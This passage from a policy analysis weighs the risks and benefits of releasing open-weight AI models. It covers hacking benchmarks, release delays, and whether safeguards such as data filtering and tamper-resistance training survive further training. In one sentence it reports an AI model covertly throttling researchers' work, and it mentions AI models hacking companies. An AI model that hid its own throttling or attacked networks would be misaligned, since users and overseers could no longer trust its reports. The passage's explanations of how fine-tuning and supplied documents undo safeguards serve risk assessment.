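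Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. The NCSC doesn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also suggests that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If so, an attack on a less protected network could already meet Meta's test of typical security.

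### What open models have reached

How far open models trail depends on the test:

| Test | When published | Open model | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, full attacks | July 2026 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, average score | July 2026 | Kimi K3: 32% | 76% |
| Vals' simulated networks, objectives met | Late 2026 | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol: 81% |

ExploitBench, the set of Chrome tasks described earlier, measures how well a model writes exploits. Vals tested how well a model gets into company networks and moves through them. The gap between GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek was wider in the harder of its two scenarios, where the model had to go through one company's network to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol met 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21.

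The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it ran its own copy of Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios in its tests. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on those scenarios. Kimi K3 made some progress on Irregular's open-ended research tasks on real software but solved none of them.

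The way Moonshot trained the model may explain its weakness in writing exploits. A US official has accused the company of training it on an Anthropic model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of that skill. Even if this explanation is right, it gives little reason to expect the gap to last. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, directly on finding flaws in controlled environments. In the company's own tests, it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

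Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI estimates that open models are generally four to seven months behind. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. This forecast assumes that open developers can repeat the latest jump in capability. AISI was unwilling to assume that they could repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

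Open models have probably already reached High, the lower of OpenAI's levels. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model that OpenAI had treated as High in February 2026 as a precaution. A developer deciding whether to release another model of that ability should compare it with GLM-5.2 and its successors. Research by the security company XBOW, described by CyberScoop, found that cheaper models, including open ones, still perform very strongly at many hacking tasks, which is a reason to compare a new model with them as well as with frontier models.

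### Whether defenders need the weights

Advocates of open release argue that attackers will get capable models anyway, so defenders should have them too. Z.ai made this case for GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". The company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

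The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the most cited example, though accounts of it differ. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect and respond to the breach. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the technology chief of a database company says that Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough.

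Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a narrower account. The company first detected the intrusion with a system that uses an unnamed language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using frontier models from commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also separates the detection from the later analysis.

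The open model, GLM-5.2, helped Hugging Face understand the attack, but the company's account gives no evidence that the model discovered or stopped it. The obstacle was the closed services' safeguards, and providers could reduce it by making exceptions for vetted security staff. Exceptions would not have kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which the company describes as another benefit of using the open model. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

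Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models, so it has an interest in what people conclude. Its evidence still seems to strongly support having some capable open model available. It is weaker evidence for publishing each new frontier model, because GLM-5.2, which was already public, was good enough for the task despite lagging the best closed models.

The best model may matter more for finding flaws, and restricted access to closed models seems to help. A social-media post quoted by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large US firms that received Mythos Preview in April. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that Anthropic had excluded, they disclosed about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on a base of 29, a gain of about 120 per cent. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been better prepared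 than other firms, and disclosed flaws aren't necessarily repaired.

Restricted access leaves out many people who need help. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13 firms, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no way to get access. Developers can help some of these people without publishing weights. Z.ai, for instance, offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. Such offers don't help organisations that can't send their code or data to an outside company, so downloadable weights have a clear advantage for them.

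### Who patches faster than attackers exploit

Equal access helps defenders only if they can repair systems before attackers use the same flaws. A company that controls its own servers can install a fix as soon as it is ready, but a hospital may have to wait until a machine is not in use. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which suggests that many take longer. An attacker who needs three hours could break in before even a prompt organisation responds.

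Publishing a fix can also help attackers, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They must then build a working exploit, which is the skill ExploitBench measures. Kimi K3's poor results on that benchmark suggest that defenders still had some time to install fixes in July 2026, at least for complex software such as browsers. That time may shrink once open models catch up with the best closed ones.

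A simple model shows how much patching speed matters. Let H be the time in which half of the patchable systems install a fix, and s the share that never will. The share still exposed t days after the fix appears is:

S(t) = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/H)

The following figures are invented and assume that 5 per cent of systems are never patched.

| Days since the fix appeared | Exposed if H is 14 days | Exposed if H is 60 days |
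|---|---|---|
| 14 | 53% | 86% |
| 30 | 27% | 72% |
| 90 | 6% | 39% |
| 180 | 5% | 17% |

Organizations that patch quickly gain almost nothing from the second 90 days, while those that patch slowly gain a lot. An average for the whole economy would hide this difference. The systems that matter most for catastrophic risk are those whose failure could kill people or stop essential services. Energy and water companies, which run such systems, often use the older equipment that is hardest to update.

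Patching also doesn't prevent some kinds of intrusion. ITPro reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. A patch can fix a flaw in an application, but it won't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor. Even if defenders are more numerous and have better models, they may therefore repair browsers and cloud services in time but still fail to stop attacks elsewhere.

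### A threshold with a waiting period

A developer can account for this race in its cyber threshold by giving defenders the model first. It would then publish the weights only after a stated period, and only if defenders had used the time to make the release safer. Z.ai did a short version of this in August 2026, when it delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

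Two weeks looks too short for patching. If H is 14 days, half of the patchable systems would still be exposed when the weights came out, even if the partners had found every flaw on the first day and fixes had appeared at once. A more realistic period has to cover finding the flaws, writing the fixes and installing them. If the first two stages take 30 days each and installation takes 90, the wait is about five months, and longer for sectors that patch slowly.

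A developer can reasonably publish a model without waiting if the most dangerous version that evaluators can make still can't complete a full attack on an ordinary network or build exploits for serious flaws. Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model, had cyber results at about that level. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it could carry out well-known attack techniques separately but could not complete a full attack scenario. Before an open release, Meta would still have needed to test modified versions.

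For a model above that level, the developer should set the period by measuring how quickly defenders make progress. The rate at which early users find new serious flaws would show whether such flaws are running out. Records from software makers would show how long fixes take to write, and scans of systems connected to the internet would show how many of those systems have installed them. Scans don't reach most internal networks, so the operators of essential services would have to report their own figures.

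The developer could then run the strongest version of its model against up-to-date software. Suppose it finds 200 serious flaws and defenders have already fixed 170. The release would give attackers 30 flaws with no fix and access to any systems that had not installed the 170 fixes. If a second test a month later finds only five unfixed flaws, the early access is working. If it still finds 30, perhaps because new software contains new flaws, more waiting may not help much unless defenders change how they work.

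A model like GPT-6 Astra is a harder case than one that mainly finds known types of flaw. A waiting period lets defenders clear a backlog of flaws, but a model that invents new techniques can keep finding ways in afterwards. Its weights should stay closed until defenders have shown that they can withstand attacks by the model itself, including on networks where security staff respond to intrusions. Tencent instead removed hacking ability from its open model Hy4 before release, which also makes the model less useful to defenders.

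Waiting has little effect on Meta's third outcome, because scams can't be patched. Evidence about that outcome would have to come from banks and online platforms, which could test whether they can detect accounts and payments run by the model. A longer wait also does nothing for systems that nobody can patch unless their owners use the time to replace them or disconnect them from the internet, as the NCSC recommends. A developer could make progress on this condition for release, but would depend on thousands of organisations it doesn't control.

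## Safeguards that stay in a downloaded model

A waiting period gives defenders time but leaves the model unchanged. A developer could also build protection into the weights to make the published model less useful to attackers. This protection has to work on a computer that the attacker controls, with nobody watching, which most safeguards on closed models can't do.

### What happens to each safeguard on release

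| Safeguard | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Account bans and monitoring | Lost for anyone who runs the model privately |
| Filters on questions and answers | Optional, because whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Trained refusals | Still in the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Abilities suppressed after training | Missing at first, but further training often restores them quickly |
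| Abilities the model never learned | Hardest to restore |

Optional filters still do some good. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on an open model, it can filter what customers ask, which will hinder an attacker who uses the chatbot but not one who downloads the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA made the same point in a joint paper, writing that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights. The two companies also warn that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance, so an honest user could weaken them by accident.

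A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after it is downloaded, but its weights also still contain the knowledge needed to answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the 2026 research survey, notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An attacker may therefore only need to find one of these modified models.

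The survey concludes that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this expensive. A good safeguard keeps C*(b) low until b is large, where C*(b) is the highest score of any version of the model an attacker could make on a budget of b.

A developer could keep more control by holding back part of the model on its own servers, or by publishing the weights in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's cooperation. Neither is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model on their own. The encryption methods are also far from ready. According to the survey, they can handle models with tens of millions of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), while large open models now have hundreds of billions.

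### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its first and longest stage of training, when it processes a vast amount of text. If the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before that stage, the model has little chance to learn it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should be harder than training it to stop refusing.

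O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Before training, they used software to search every document for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9.36 per cent of those in a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training.

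In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final set and restored the harmless ones, so the team removed only 4.96 per cent of that set. The small model was trained partly on examples labelled by experts and used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for the main training.

The team then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing among four options would score 25. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

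To imitate an attacker, the team trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. The best protections added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters because many companies fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

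O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Many of the removed documents were harmless, so a filter this broad could make a model less useful to biologists.

### When the attacker supplies what is missing

The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about text they had never seen. An attacker could exploit this by giving the model papers or a search tool.

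How much this helps depends on who the attacker is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But experts are better than novices at finding such documents. The survey suggests that the same may be true of models, but reports that nobody has directly tested this in large ones. Filtering therefore probably works best against novices, who may not know which papers to look for, and less well against a trained team that already has the papers and wants help using them.

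The resistance to further training was also limited in absolute terms. The simulated attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Anyone who can train a model for 100 steps can probably train it for several thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the main obstacle, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A real attacker would need more dangerous material, which may be harder to get. But OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget for computing alone, and such an attacker could probably pay for data too.

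The results may not carry over to the models that developers now publish. The test models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge rather than the ability to help with an experiment. The survey says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. It also reports that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. O'Brien and Casper helped write the survey, so its generally favourable view of filtering is not independent confirmation of their study.

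Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can behave badly without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of documents that a filter can remove. This hypothesis would explain why filtering can remove facts about viruses but not make a model reliably refuse harmful requests. Filtering may also be less effective for very narrow scientific topics. The survey cites work in which filtering them did not produce a durable safeguard.

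### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, and a developer may discover only at the end that it didn't work. Many researchers have therefore tried to suppress dangerous abilities in a finished model in a way that survives further training.

One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text produces different internal activity than before, while harmless text produces the same activity. This is meant to disrupt only the model's processing of dangerous material. Other methods simulate an attacker's modifications during training and adjust the model so that those modifications have less effect.

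Developers of these methods often report that a model withstood further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tried to break the protections, according to the survey, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks because one step usually covers several examples. Still, many protections failed within dozens of steps, including some designed to resist tampering.

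Protections that last longer can damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test TAR, a well-known method, partly because two other groups had found that it resisted further training poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated areas. Making a model useless would also make it safe, so a claim of tamper resistance means little without a measure of what the model can still do.

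The results may be weak because of how fine-tuning works. O'Brien and colleagues cite research by Jain and others, who found that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Further training can then revive those abilities with few examples. The survey says that methods applied after training may have a fundamental limit, but it also suggests trying them for longer or during the original training.

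Developers who test a protection only against the attacks it was built to resist will tend to overestimate how long it lasts. Researchers usually train a model against a narrow set of attacks, and a protection that survives those may fail against others, or even against the same attack with different settings.

O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to filtering made it harder for a model to use dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, and found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering.

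### Tencent's claim about Hy4

The Chinese company Tencent applied data filtering to hacking in its Hy4 model. When it announced Hy4 on 4 November 2026, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. It says it trained the model on defensive security data and prioritised proofs of concept (code that shows a flaw is real). The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that the company removed material on developing exploits, on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and on penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

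Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* adds that this finding applied to "the tested areas". This evidence doesn't establish that Hy4 lost its hacking skills and kept its defensive ones. Even with lessons on hacking removed from its training data, a model may work out how to hack from what it knows about programming.

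There is some reason to think it could. Tencent's own tests found that Hy4 was better than an earlier preview version at tasks that included programming and working as an agent, both of which an attacker needs to do. A proof of concept is also partway to an exploit. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* that its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,726 flaws in the Linux kernel and helped develop exploits for 948. The same model helped write patches for Firefox.

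But finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on a test of reproducing known flaws and 25.95 per cent on a test of turning flaws into working exploits. Scores from different tests are not directly comparable, but these suggest that a model can be good at one skill and poor at the other. Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness in writing exploits. Tencent's claim is therefore plausible for Hy4 as published.

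It is much less clear that the effect will last. Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November under a licence that permits modification, along with a safety evaluation card and fine-tuning resources (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). Two days earlier it had released a smaller model, Hy4 flash, with a base version for further training (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment*, 2026). Filtering leaves no refusal for an attacker to remove, but the attacker can still try to teach the model what was filtered out.

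### A test that could confirm the claim

The best test would compare Hy4 with a copy that Tencent had trained the same way but on unfiltered data. Only Tencent could make that copy, and at this size it would be very expensive. A cheaper option is to do the experiment with a smaller model. Outside testers could also compare Hy4 with the preview version, which has the same 770 billion parameters and whose weights Tencent released in August. That comparison is less exact because Hy4 differs from the preview in other ways, and Tencent may have filtered the preview's training data too.

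Testers would give both models tasks in finding flaws, fixing them, building exploits and attacking a complete simulated network. If the claim is right, Hy4 should do about as well as the other model on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the others. The defensive tasks should include analysing a real intrusion, as Hugging Face's staff had to do in July 2026. Defenders use reverse engineering to study malicious software and penetration testing to check their own networks, so a model that writes good patches could still have lost skills they need.

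The testers would then spend the same amount on attack training and better tools for each model, and repeat the tests. Suppose that before this training the unfiltered model builds exploits for 20 per cent of flaws and Hy4 for 4 per cent. If the scores after training are 26 and 8 per cent, the filter still works. If they are 26 and 24 per cent, an attacker needs only one round of training to undo most of the filter's effect.

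Even if the result lasted, attackers who can use another open model would still have the skill, but Hy4 would add little to what they already had. If other developers did the same, open models might become useful for ordinary programming without getting much better at attacks. Moonshot limited the hacking abilities of its newest model in October, so the approach may be spreading among Chinese companies.

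### How much a safeguard should count

A developer deciding whether to release a model should count a safeguard only to the extent that it held in the worst-case evaluation. In the earlier example, a developer allowed for future progress by holding back any model that scored above 42 points. Suppose a model would reach 55 without a filter, and these are its scores with one:

| Version tested | Score | Reduction due to the filter |
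|---|---|---|
| As published | 20 | 35 |
| After the best further training within the budget | 38 | 17 |
| After the same training, with documents and a search tool | 47 | 8 |

The first two scores are below the limit, but the third is above it, so the developer should not publish the weights. The filter made the model less dangerous, but not by enough. The decision depends only on the highest score, so the developer doesn't need an unfiltered copy to make it, though such a copy would show whether the filter was worthwhile.

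The evaluators should include people who did not design the safeguard, and they should combine different kinds of attack, since combined attacks defeated every defence in the *Deep Ignorance* study. They should continue until they have used the assumed attacker's budget, rather than stopping after a fixed number of steps. If nobody has tested a safeguard this way, the developer should not count it as reducing risk.

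In biology, a developer could give filtering some weight as a safeguard. Much of the dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small share of documents, and a novice may not know how to replace what the filter removes. Filtering might therefore bring a model that is slightly too helpful to novices back below the threshold. It is likely to protect less against trained teams, who can collect documents and data themselves. Black and colleagues partly restored the abilities that Evo's developers had tried to leave out. Biologists with good reasons to use the model can supply their own papers, so a filtered model is still somewhat useful to them.

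Offensive cyber skills are harder to separate from useful ones. A developer can leave out training data on writing exploits, but it can't leave out programming, which is one of the main reasons people want these models. The survey treats as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. OpenAI trained gpt-oss in hacking with little effect, which suggests that the skill is not always easy to add, but a more capable model might gain more from such training. Until tests show that a filter like Tencent's still works after retraining, a developer should base the length of any waiting period on what the retrained model can do.

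## The benefits of open weights and how to weigh them

While a developer waits for defenders to catch up, people who could have used the weights for good go without them. The developer has to count that loss when deciding whether to release, and should measure benefits from the same baseline as risks. A developer who says that a new model adds little danger because similar open models already exist must accept that it also adds little benefit for people who can use those models instead.

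### What users gain from having the weights

The clearest figures on the benefits of open weights are about cost. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that American companies use Chinese open-weight models mainly for their cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that a US model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one through an API. In August, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines.

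Cybernews reports that the European online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

These figures are weaker evidence of the value of the next release. Revolut made its savings with models that were already public, so another open model would have to be better or cheaper to add anything. The 30-fold gap is between hosted services, and the committees did not estimate what it costs a company to run a model itself. Closed models are getting cheaper too. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 per cent less than an earlier version.

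The value of customisation is harder to estimate. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". A closed provider can sell fine-tuning as a service, but it decides what customers may change and for how long.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models. Someone with the weights can choose where the data goes. In Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, for instance, Airbnb said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US providers, which keep its data separate. A hosted service could offer similar privacy by making it impossible for its own staff to read what users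 write, but then the staff couldn't watch for misuse.

The evidence that open weights help independent research consists mostly of examples. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, describes AI researchers who discovered that the company's Fable 5 model was covertly throttling their work. Anthropic responded by making the throttling visible. A provider could supply much of the benefit of open weights by giving vetted researchers full access to a model, including its internal workings. But the provider would still choose the researchers, some of whom would be looking for faults in its product.

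Independence from the provider and its government is the benefit of open weights that guarded access is least able to supply. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. A foreign hospital that relied on them would have lost access through no fault of its own, whereas weights on its own computers would have kept working. Countries without a leading laboratory have noticed this risk. Bergen and Mackenzie's *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* reports that the French company Mistral recently released an open-weight model as a sovereign option for Europe. Nobody can take back released weights, which protects the hospital but also lets a criminal keep using them.

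### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Mistral, Palantir, Nvidia and Meta, published an open letter to US policymakers, which appears on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. They argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, strengthen competition, and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. They ask for computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared data and testing tools, and no premature restrictions.

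The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and can hardly trace modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect. They don't say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights closed. Their argument about cost also applies best to models below the frontier, since they advise organisations to reserve the most capable models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else.

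Hugging Face and the non-profit Mozilla were among the first to sign the letter, and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, joined later. The Open Source Initiative was not on the list in early August, but it had earlier welcomed the marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the framework, take a more conditional position than the letter's. Their answer depends on the kind of misuse and may change as models and defences change.

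Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's site. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He opposes banning US businesses from using Chinese open models, since legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

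Amodei disagrees with the letter on defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where defence is slow. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* objects that he doesn't say what should happen once open models have dangerous hacking abilities, which the industry expects within a year.

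In October, Princen was less careful, telling Bloomberg TV that with open models, "by definition, there's more risk". This is roughly right if he was comparing open and closed releases of the same model, because publishing the weights removes the provider's controls. But a weak open model can be much safer than a strong closed one, and the size of the extra risk doesn't follow from a definition. Princen's claim also fits badly with Amodei's view that testing should decide the matter.

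Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, replied that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His reply addresses the worry about companies deploying insecure software but not the worry about misuse, because an attacker who downloads a model has no reason to repair it.

### Zuckerberg's argument about power

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open source would keep power out of a few companies' hands (Fortune, 2025). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he applies the idea to superintelligence, AI that goes beyond human ability. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was more worried about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

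He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure those systems. He concludes that the scenario most dangerous to the balance of power is one in which leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

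The lawyer example works because the two sides of a lawsuit use the same tool against each other. It doesn't extend to biology, because if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, a neighbour with the same model is no safer. Zuckerberg treats biology separately and admits that there are few precedents to judge the risk by. He points out that for decades people have been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely done serious damage. He would control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. He would also change strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but by then the developer of an open model could change only its next release.

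His examples also require everyone to have access to a model, which is possible without publishing its weights. Much of the essay describes assistants that Meta would run on its own servers and offer free to billions of people. They would all have the lawyer, but on Meta's terms. Open weights would add protection against Meta, and his argument for publishing them depends on how valuable that protection is.

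Zuckerberg also argues that US restrictions help foreign laboratories. He writes that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead, and that limits on training data already put American open models at a disadvantage. He would remove those limits and leave foreign open models unrestricted. But he accepts that when the American lead is longer than a few months, spending more time on new risks may produce safer solutions. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) shares the concern about falling behind China but calls for the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

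One critic, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone could control something far more capable than people (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He called for governments to pause advanced AI development. His question is mainly about misalignment, so it is much less relevant if misuse is the only catastrophic risk. But he also pointed to recent cases where AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies, which are still relevant to misuse.

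Matt Lane, of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important for protection against AI hacking. But he said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models, and that Microsoft sells closed models and hosts open ones. Meta can afford to give models away while its rivals have to charge for theirs, because it gets most of its money from advertising. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports advertising revenue of $59.36 billion in a single quarter. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Meta's recent models had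 fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness could help set the company apart.

Anthropic sells access to closed models. It was preparing to list its shares when Princen, who leads much of its sales work, warned about its cheaper competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

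A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves some extra weight, although motives don't show who is right. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is an example, since he acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI also signed the July letter, although they mostly sell closed models. Their support is weaker evidence because signing did not oblige them to publish anything. According to The State of AI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have no commercial stake.

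### Counting the people who hold a closed model

If misuse is the only danger, concentrated power is the same kind of risk as bioterrorism, although Zuckerberg presents it as a different kind. Company leaders could use a closed model to seize power, or a government could use one to crush its opponents. The formula E[H] = N × P × h already includes such owners and states, and the harm they could do might be as large as a pandemic's.

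Publishing the weights then has two effects on expected harm:

change in expected harm = harm added by outside attackers − harm by the model's holders that publication prevents

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the holders of a closed model seize power, and that this would be as bad as 10 million deaths. The second figure is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. The expected harm is then the equivalent of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that publishing the weights would add 500 expected deaths a year from outside attackers. Publication would be worthwhile if it made a seizure of power 80 per cent less likely, because it would prevent the equivalent of 800 deaths a year. If it made a seizure only 20 per cent less likely, it would prevent the equivalent of 200 and do more harm than good.

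There are reasons to expect the smaller effect. A company can publish one model and keep a stronger one for itself. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will be safer than attackers because they can run more copies of the same model, but a company or government with huge data centres would have the same advantage over ordinary citizens. A regime may also be able to train its own model. Amodei fears that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to an army and a security service.

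Open weights seem better at limiting lesser kinds of power, such as the power to cut off a customer, raise prices or decide which questions a model will answer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, worries about governments interfering with access to information and services, and the US government cut off access in June 2026 when it banned foreign users. Limiting these powers is a real benefit even if failing to do so wouldn't cause a catastrophe. An analyst who has already counted this benefit under competition or independence shouldn't count it again here.

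Other measures, such as letting outsiders inspect how a company uses its own models, might restrain those who hold powerful models with less risk than releasing the weights. Meta has given its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases and to check that each release meets them. As Zuckerberg describes it, that power doesn't cover models that Meta keeps for internal use, which he considers the most dangerous.

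### Three rules and one invented case

People who agree on all the benefits and risks can still disagree about whether to publish, because they use different rules to weigh them.

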